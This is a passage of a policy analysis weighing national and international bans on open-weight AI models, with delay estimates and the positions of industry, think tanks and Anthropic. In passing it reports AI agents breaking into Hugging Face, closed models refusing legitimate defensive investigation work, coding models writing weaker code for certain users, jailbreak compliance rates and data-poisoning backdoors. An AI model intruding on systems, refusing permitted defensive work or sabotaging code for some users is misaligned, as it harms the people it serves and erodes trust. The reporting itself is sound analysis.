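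Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify for this exemption if it restricts commercial use or requires large users to buy a separate licence. Kimi K3's terms and the modified MIT licence that Mistral has used would therefore probably not qualify.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed. Their developers have to test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. By the usual estimate, Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass the Act's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of pretraining, fewer than Reflection used for Beam. Mistral Large 4 would need about 34 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is just below the threshold, but the Commission can designate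 models below it as systemic risks.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act still covers a free model if the developer offers it as part of its business. A Chinese lab with no assets in Europe might ignore such an order, though a European developer would find that hard. Neither could recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

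South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and manage risks. Motif 3's pretraining used about a hundredth as many. The law does not forbid developers from publishing weights, and the government has been encouraging them to do so.

China has no publicly known rule against open release, but Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Outlook India reported this in July, and the House Homeland Security Committee repeated it in November. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. China's State Council has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which suggests support for open release.

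Beijing could presumably impose a release ban by adding model weights to its existing list of export-controlled technologies. China already requires licences to export technologies on that list, and it added some AI techniques in 2020, during the dispute over TikTok.

### Where a government can stop a copy

Weights start on the developer's machines. Most developers then upload them to Hugging Face, where users and cloud companies download them and may pass them on. A government has different powers at each step.

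| Where the weights are | What a government can do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Forbid publication by developers under its authority | Foreign developers |
| Hugging Face | Order the site to remove the model | Copies people have already downloaded |
| Foreign mirror sites | Order internet providers to block them | New addresses and private connections |
| Peer-to-peer networks | Prosecute people who share the files | Most individual users |
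| Cloud companies | Forbid domestic hosts to run the model | Hosts abroad |
| Private machines | Require companies to disclose or delete it | People who hide their copies |

In early 2023 Meta gave the first Llama weights only to approved researchers, but within days someone had shared them over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server that a government can close. Mistral chose the same method to publish Mistral 7B in September 2023.

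MacCarthy still thinks a ban could work. Most people get a model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which can reduce access without stopping everyone. He says forcing dangerous models underground would make them much less attractive to ordinary companies.

This argument is strongest for large models. A person with a 100-megabit home connection could download Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in about 35 hours and store it on a two-terabyte drive, but would need at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to run it. Most users would have to rent those chips, so a ban on cloud hosting would stop many of them from using the model. Such a ban would do little to limit use of Muse Glimmer, which fits on one consumer graphics card.

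A ban on American hosts would also affect careful businesses first. According to Outlook India, Airbnb said it runs its few Chinese open-source models only through approved American providers. A criminal group could avoid the ban by renting servers in another country. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosting is the main difficulty, and proposes that the United States use access to its market as leverage to seek China's cooperation against dangerous models.

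NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* points out that if one country prohibits open weights and others don't, it must somehow keep its citizens from reaching models published elsewhere. That would require blocking foreign websites and could create a "splinter-net", with different parts of the internet available in different countries. NTIA also warns that the risks will persist if other countries capable of building such models don't restrict them too.

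China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers use mirror sites and ModelScope, a similar service from Alibaba, which suggests that blocking has limited effects. The United States would find blocking harder, both legally and politically. Congress abandoned a bill to block foreign piracy sites in 2012 after huge public protests.

Hugging Face is the easiest place for Washington to intervene. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. The sale doesn't give Washington any new legal authority over Hugging Face, which was already American. But Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips to many countries, which gives officials more informal influence over the site's owner. In November President Trump also lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according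 to Lau and colleagues. But Nvidia has good reason to resist pressure to restrict open models, because it profits when people run them, and it has publicly opposed further restrictions.

Once a company has built a model into its own product, outsiders may not know it is there. The House Homeland Security Committee contrasts this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace. Inspectors could find that equipment on a tower, but a company can rename a model and sell it inside another service. The House investigation therefore recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. This would help honest suppliers comply with a use ban, but officials would still need a way to check the lists.

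## What a ban would change, case by case

In debates about bans, "closing the gap" has two meanings. People who worry about misuse want to stop the supply of downloadable models that are only months behind the frontier, which they see as a gap in the defences. Those who worry about competition want their own country's open models to catch up with the best closed ones. A ban can help with one of these goals and hinder the other.

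### How long a ban would delay access

Someone who doesn't care where a model comes from will pick the best one available. The worldwide lag therefore equals the smallest lag among the countries that still release weights. On 1 December 2026 the smallest was China's, at 3.0 months. If a ban stops some countries from releasing weights, the worldwide lag becomes the smallest lag among the rest, and the ban delays access by the increase.

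| Case | Best remaining source | Lag after the ban | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US bans use of Chinese models: Americans who obey | United States | 5.7 months | 2.7 months |
| The US bans use of Chinese models: everyone else | China | 3.0 months | None |
| The US bans its own releases | China | 3.0 months | None |
| The US and China both stop releasing | France | 7 to 12 months | 4 to 9 months |
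| All six countries with an estimated lag stop | Unknown | Unknown | Probably over 9 months |

If America banned the use of Chinese models, the best open-weight model available to law-abiding Americans would be Amazon's Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though criminals could still download Kimi. How far a ban would set Americans back depends heavily on the date. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the ten best open-weight models were all Chinese, and that the best alternatives were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. By the ECI scores at the end of May, a ban would have set Americans back 11 months, the gap between Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss-120b. Gemma 4 had no ECI score, so the real setback may have been smaller, but it was almost certainly larger than in December.

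If the United States banned its own releases instead, the worldwide lag would not change, because Kimi would still be the best open model. People who refuse to use Chinese models would lose one to six months by moving from Ergo to Mistral Large 4. Many others would switch to Chinese models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that such a ban probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress and would turn the rest of the world toward Chinese models.

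A joint American and Chinese ban would leave France in the lead. If France joined the ban, South Korea would lead and the delay would rise to between 9 and 13 months. If South Korea joined too, Canada would lead and the delay would reach 17 to 21 months. Nobody has measured how far behind the remaining countries would be if all six stopped, but developers in Japan or India are probably further behind than South Korea's.

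China could also be the only country to stop releasing open-weight models. Ergo would then be the best open model available to anyone, and the whole world would face the same 2.7-month delay that an American use ban would impose on Americans.

These results depend on how far China trails the frontier on the day of the ban. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) covers 23 successive record-setting open models on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. The time since a closed model first reached the same score ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3. In a period like the end of 2024, when the leading open model trailed closed models by almost ten months, banning it would have made much less difference, provided that another country's open models were close behind it.

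### Corrections to the simple calculation

Weights that developers have already released shorten the delay. A release ban on 1 December would not remove Kimi K3.1 Pro from anyone's disk, so on that day it would delay nothing. The worldwide lag would then grow by a day every day, until a country outside the ban released something better than Kimi. If L is the old lag, M is the lag of the best remaining country, and t is the number of months since the ban, the delay is

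the smaller of t and M − L

Under a joint American and Chinese ban, the delay would reach three months after the ban had lasted three months, then level off at somewhere between four and nine months. The frontier reached Kimi's level on 1 September 2026, so if France stays 7 to 12 months behind, it will pass that level between April and September 2027. If no country released anything better, the delay would grow by a month every month without limit. A use ban, by contrast, can forbid people to run copies they already have, so Americans could lose the full 2.7 months at once.

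Further training can also improve old weights. Mistral made Large 4 better at coding with three weeks of extra training, and a French or Korean company could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro and publish the result. The company might pass the old leader sooner by starting from Kimi than by building on a domestic base model.

Labs could also shorten the delay by relocating. Moonshot's researchers could in principle move to a country without a ban and resume publishing, in which case the delay would last about as long as the move. A few dozen people can move more easily than a data centre, but they would still need chips, and the United States controls exports of the best ones to many countries.

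A leak could have a larger effect. If someone stole Claude Fable 5.2 and published its weights, the worldwide lag between open-weight models and the frontier would fall to zero, even with bans in force. Release bans don't prevent theft, and they might make it more tempting by removing the legal alternative.

The delay would grow if labs could no longer learn from Chinese and American models. France's lag is 7 to 12 months now, when Mistral can examine DeepSeek's weights and read Moonshot's papers. In the earlier example of a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power, the lag would grow from 11 months to 13 if fewer published methods cut the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to twofold. Many national projects would suffer more because they build mainly on American base models. They could still use existing base models, so the damage would build up over several years.

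Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing warned in July it would retaliate against any penalties on Chinese AI companies. If Beijing responded to an American use ban by ending open releases, the 2.7-month delay would extend to every country.

Public benchmarks may overstate how capable Chinese models are. If China is five months behind rather than three, an American use ban would set Americans back less than a month.

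Even a short delay can help defend against hacking. Models such as GLM-5.3 can already turn published security fixes into attacks, and software companies could use a few extra months to speed up their updates. By contrast, a ban on cloud hosting would only temporarily limit who can run a given level of capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

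### Would protection help American open models?

A use ban would create customers for American open models. Uren (2026), reviewing the House committees' November 2026 report for the website Lawfare, writes that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A ban on Chinese models would therefore have forced between 30% and 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter to move to other models. The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because they miss companies that run models privately. But OpenRouter's customers choose it to switch between models, so its figures could also overstate how much the wider economy depends on Chinese ones.

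American open developers wouldn't necessarily get all this business, because some customers would move to closed models and others would use less AI. The House report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, although by December the difference depended on which models were compared. Ergo, for example, costs more than three times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 did in July, but much less than Kimi K3. Developers also earn nothing when customers download their weights for free, so protection would help Amazon, which sells hosting, more than a non-profit like Ai2.

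Startups fear that a ban would mainly benefit the closed labs. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reports that nearly 200 companies warned a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. The Atlantic Council cites a letter from the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other signatories, which includes a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. That figure covers open models from every country, so it doesn't establish that hundreds of firms would fail without the Chinese ones.

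Some companies are moving away from Chinese models even without a ban. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so Cursor has an alternative that most startups lack.

The effect on science would be uneven. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million research articles for mentions of language models, then trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. He found 157,446 papers that used one. He then separated papers that used a single family of models, usually as a tool, from those that used several, usually to compare them.

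| Model family | Single-family papers, January–June 2026 | Multi-family papers, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed versions) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (China) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (United States) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (United States) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral (France) | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss (United States) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

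Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of the open-weight use in single-family papers and appeared in about 27% of all single-family papers. Most of this use came from researchers with links to China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that Chinese open models appear in 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation, but only 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Twice as many papers in the second group used open models from elsewhere. An American use ban would therefore disrupt less applied research than Qwen's popularity suggests.

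AI research itself would lose more. A team that compares language models can hardly leave out Qwen, which appears in almost as many papers covering several model families as GPT does. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Exempting research would prevent much of this loss, but the exemption would also have to cover the cloud companies that researchers rent computing from.

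American developers would also lose models they build on. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models. Banning those releases would remove some American competitors along with the Chinese ones.

China is the best example in favour of protecting domestic labs. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, so Chinese labs developed with little competition from the strongest closed models. But they could download Llama freely, and many started by building on it. An American ban on Chinese weights would protect American labs, but it would also stop them from building on Chinese models.

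American releases in 2026 also suggest that the country's open-weight developers don't need protection. Inkling 2 Small and Ergo both came out within five months of Kimi K3, without a general ban on Chinese models. Competition from Kimi may even have led their developers to try harder. A use ban might attract more investment, but it would also reduce the pressure to match Moonshot, and it would give OpenAI and Anthropic no new reason to publish their weights.

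### The industry letter and the think tanks against bans

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use a cheap model for ordinary work, prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a closed lab would miss. They also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

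Open-weight models can help defenders when closed models refuse. After OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models, broke into Hugging Face in July, the American company first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. Both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. Hugging Face finished the investigation with an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

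This is only one incident, and closed labs could avoid a repeat by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals. It also doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Attackers can use GLM-5.2 too, and they don't need approval to deploy what they make with it, while a hospital may take weeks to install a security update.

The Decoder points out that most of the letter's signatories have business interests in open models, and that Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services. Mistral and Cohere, which publish their own weights, also signed. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the letter is weakest where the signatories have the most to lose, because they oppose premature restrictions without describing any danger that would justify restricting open models.

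Brookings adds that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese carmakers gained ground abroad. The comparison supports the finding that an American use ban would not change supply in the rest of the world. It is less convincing on innovation, because a ban would deprive American developers of models they can download and improve, a loss the tariffs did not impose on American carmakers. Brookings also claims that critics offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security, which overlooks several published tests.

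The Atlantic Council would punish conduct rather than forbid code. The government can prosecute people who use false accounts to copy a model, restrict access to chips, and decline to buy products it distrusts. But many of the people running the false accounts are in China, beyond the reach of American prosecutors, and a prosecution after an attack doesn't take back the weights that made it possible. The think tank also cites earlier alarms over encryption and Linux, neither of which led to an outright ban, but Linux is a poor precedent for a model that can write working attacks.

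### The case for selective bans

In July, officials considered much wider measures than they adopted. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that the options included barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

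Legislators' main concern is dependence. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told Jones that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities that put Americans' data and businesses at risk" (*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese systems would give Beijing leverage and more ways to spy "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". It also wants governments to judge the models by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones.

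The strongest evidence for restricting government use comes from tests of the code Chinese models write. The Manhattan Institute describes two such tests. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if those subjects were irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. One of the three, Qwen3-Coder, had a 130% increase in its vulnerability score.

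These results don't prove sabotage, because four models are a small sample and a model can learn odd associations from censored training data without anyone intending it. An agency still has to care about the flaws whatever their cause, and it can't easily remove signs of whom it works for from the files the model processes.

A different CAISI test found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Openness alone doesn't explain the weakness of DeepSeek's models, because OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as any of the DeepSeek models in the same study.

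Backdoors are harder to rule out. Researchers at Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned documents can plant one, according to the Manhattan Institute. But if so few are enough, an outsider could also slip them into an American lab's training data, so a ban based on nationality would remove only part of the risk.

Uren similarly finds the House report "a bit handwavy" on security, because hidden flaws are a danger with any AI system. He notes that DoorDash, one of the companies the committees examined, already treats all output from its models as untrusted and checks model files for tampering. Running the weights on American servers also prevents the developer from seeing customers' data, which addresses one of the legislators' original concerns.

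Selective bans on government use are nevertheless easy to defend. Based on December's lags, they set agencies back by less than three months of progress, and they don't affect startups or researchers. In their July letter to DoorDash, the committee chairmen accepted that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models and called for tailored safeguards in high-risk uses (House Homeland Security Committee). That reasoning could justify safeguards for software that controls a power station, but not a ban on Chinese models for a company that sorts restaurant reviews.

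### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic was the only leading American lab that declined to sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

The greater of his two main fears is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. It could do this with a secret model, so it makes no difference whether Chinese companies publish their weights or American businesses use them. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models may be more dangerous here, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The delay calculation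 supports him because a use ban leaves criminals with the same models as before, except where it makes hosting harder to rent.

Amodei proposes to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models from startups and universities. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while protecting the population would take years. If he is right, the four to nine months gained from a joint American and Chinese ban would do little against that danger.

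In practice, the tests would be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to judge them with their safeguards removed. An open model could fail where a closed model with the same knowledge passed. Above some level of capability, mandatory testing would therefore amount to a ban on releasing open weights. Amodei hopes that new training methods could prevent this. Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on modular training, which might make open models safer to publish.

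Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. If only the United States enforced it and American open models failed, it would have the same effect as an American release ban and would not delay open models worldwide. He thinks China might cooperate against the threat of biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

Critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic had already set out its position in Amodei's post and declined to comment on a later Times article about the dispute.

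The reports and the denial may both be true, because a company could lobby hard for controls on chips and distillation, which restrict Chinese developers without banning open weights. Anthropic would gain from these controls because they would weaken cheaper rivals. Amodei concedes that even the ban he opposes would protect American AI companies from competition. His public proposals should be judged on their merits, but his denial covers only a ban on open-weight models as a category, not other restrictions that would have some of the same effects.

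### An international halt

The best argument for an international halt comes from the delay table. Every narrower ban leaves some country releasing models, so it delays stronger open models by no more than that country's lag. Only an agreement covering all the capable countries could stop the supply of stronger open weights while the agreement lasted. A halt might also be the only measure that gives people time to prepare for dangers that take years to defend against.

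A global agreement would be fragile for the same reason. If South Korea alone refused to join, the delay would never exceed 9 to 13 months, and South Korea would have the world's best new open models. Refusing would become more attractive as more countries joined. Inspectors would also need to detect secret training and stop leaks. Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier open models would remain in circulation.

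The effects of an agreement depend heavily on what it stops. If the closed labs paused while open developers carried on, open models would catch up with the frontier within months, and the most capable AI would be free to download. If only open releases stopped, the closed labs would pull steadily further ahead. Governments would then have to trust a few companies with capabilities that no outsider could examine or reproduce, and the industry letter describes that concentration as a danger in itself. Stopping both would avoid these problems but would require much more of the leading labs and their governments.

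Some people inside the labs want the option of slowing down. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies in petitioning the American government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development. This is far less than a halt, but any halt would need such tools, especially ways to check that rivals had stopped too.

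### More American releases

The House committees also proposed a way to replace the models their restrictions would remove. They found no American open model with the "price and performance the market demands", according to Mint. Their report recommends a national initiative that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to frontier models for training. Federal agencies would be the first customers. Uren considers this the best idea in the report and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it, because it could let American rivals distil their models legally.

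In the earlier example, a threefold saving in computation nearly halved the lag, so lawful distillation could shorten it considerably. American developers who already distil from Kimi or GLM, as Thinking Machines has done, would gain less, but Claude would be a better teacher model than either. The shortage the committees described was already easing, since Amazon released Ergo 11 days after they published their findings.

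The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead. The leading labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect competitors that cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators had judged the risks. A schedule would help businesses that hesitate to build on American weights because they don't know whether there will be another release. More permissive licences would help too. Among open models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

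The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. They must be strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so valuable that the labs refuse to release them. To match Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 December, a lab would have had to open a model at least as good as Fable 5.1, which was three months old. To match Ergo, it would have needed one as good as Fable 5, from June. If labs opened each model a year after its launch, the releases would be weaker than what Amazon already gives away. Labs still earn money from models three to six months old, so the legal protection would have to be worth a lot to them.

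Safety concerns narrow the zone further. According to Epoch AI's figures, open models trail closed ones by more in hacking than Chinese models trail American ones in general ability, so an American model that matched Kimi overall could be considerably better at hacking. Developers could leave some of the dangerous material out of the training data, though this would also weaken some useful skills. Or they could publish a smaller model trained on the large one's outputs, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Chinese labs could also learn from American weights, and could train their own models to copy the full token probabilities without needing false accounts.

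More American releases would do far more than a use ban to help with catching up, but they would work directly against ending the supply. If an American lab published a model stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the worldwide lag would fall below three months for everyone, including criminals and hospitals. The House committees can support such releases without contradicting themselves because their main fear is dependence on China. A government that mainly fears misuse should want fewer near-frontier weights from both American and Chinese labs.
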